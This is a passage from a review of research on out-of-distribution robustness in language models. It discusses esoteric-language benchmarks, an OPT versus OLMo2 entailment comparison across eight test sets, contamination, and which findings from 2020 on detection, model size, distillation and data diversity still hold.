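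Researchers can also look for text that is rare instead of new. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) asks models to write programs in esoteric programming languages, which hardly anyone uses, and treats mainstream languages as the ID reference. This restores something like the 2020 comparison between familiar and unfamiliar versions of one task. But the unfamiliar languages may also be harder to program in, so the performance gap may reflect difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. The most controlled option is to train a small model from scratch, as Suresh and colleagues did, but people don't use that kind of model.

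### Does robustness on one test predict robustness on another?

Correlations calculated by Boglioni and colleagues suggest that the result of even a clean test may not apply to other shifts. Models that did better than expected on one entailment dataset did not reliably do so on another, whichever dataset they had trained on. The researchers used OPT models of 2.7 to 30 billion parameters and OLMo2 models of 7 to 32 billion. They fine-tuned each one three times on 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI, then repeated the experiment with 64 and 32 examples. The models answered "Yes" or "No" to a prompt, so they needed no new output layer. The researchers removed the neutral examples from all eight datasets, so chance accuracy was 50% on each.

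The average scores show how much a conclusion can depend on the test. The table gives the accuracy of the two largest models after training on 128 MNLI examples.

| Model | MNLI (ID) | SNLI | SciTail | RTE | HANS | WNLI | ANLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion | 89.0 | 86.8 | 74.7 | 71.2 | 59.3 | 50.7 | 53.0 | 48.6 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion | 87.4 | 81.8 | 53.7 | 69.2 | 61.5 | 68.2 | 68.3 | 66.9 |

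OPT and OLMo2 have similar ID accuracy, but which one looks far more robust depends on the test set. OPT leads by 21 points on SciTail, a set of science exam questions, while OLMo2 leads by 18 points on PAWS, where OPT is at chance. Some of the averages are unreliable (OLMo2's MNLI accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 points across the three runs), but those on PAWS vary by less than 3 points.

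Contamination could be part of the explanation. Boglioni and colleagues checked whether either family had seen the test sets in pretraining, but the results were mostly inconclusive. The models were also fine-tuned, not just prompted, though it is hard to see why a prompted model would be more consistent across tests. The result is a good reason not to rely on a single OOD benchmark for any model.

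### Which of the 2020 findings can still be stated?

The finding about detection needs the least revision. A developer can choose which texts count as familiar and measure how well a detector separates other texts from them, whatever the model saw in pretraining. She can also test an older model on the same texts for comparison. The 2020 numbers won't carry over to large language models, partly because, as *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* notes, these models differ from BERT in scale, pretraining objective and how people use them. Such a detector also can't identify whether a text is new to the language model itself, which is the information that would have helped with the citations in *HALLMARK*.

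The claim that pretrained transformers lose less accuracy than earlier models has no direct equivalent for prompted models, because a ConvNet built on word2vec cannot be prompted. A researcher could test a prompted model and a fine-tuned ConvNet on the same new text, but only the ConvNet would have an in-distribution score, so the prompted model would have no drop in accuracy to compare with the ConvNet's.

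Researchers can restate the claim about model size if they fix a reference dataset in advance and give every model the same examples. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* did this with two sets of film reviews, though with only 100 test reviews per score. But developers often train larger models on more or different text, so a larger model whose performance drops less on the second dataset may simply have seen more text that resembles it.

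The warning about distillation can be restated in a similar way, by comparing a large model and its distilled version on one familiar and one unfamiliar test. Both models' training data would need checking. If the distilled model's data contained more near-copies of the familiar test, the distilled model would seem to have lost robustness only because those copies had raised its score on that test.

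The finding about diverse pretraining data most needs a new definition of out-of-distribution. Each kind of text added to diversify the data also makes some test more familiar, so the diversity of the data and the novelty of the test change together. Controlled training avoids this problem. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on prompts that follow simple rules and varied how strongly each token was tied to one role. It then reversed the roles in the test, so that a model relying on those associations would answer incorrectly.

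With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, models generalized after training without such ties, but failed the reversed test when the ties had been complete. With a larger vocabulary, they passed however strong the ties had been. The more varied training data had led them to learn the rule even when the shortcut always worked in training. This is cleaner evidence for the benefit of diversity than the comparison of RoBERTa with BERT Large, because the researchers knew exactly what was unfamiliar to the models. But the prompts were artificial and followed a known rule, and nobody has an equally clear way to tell what a model trained on web text has not seen.
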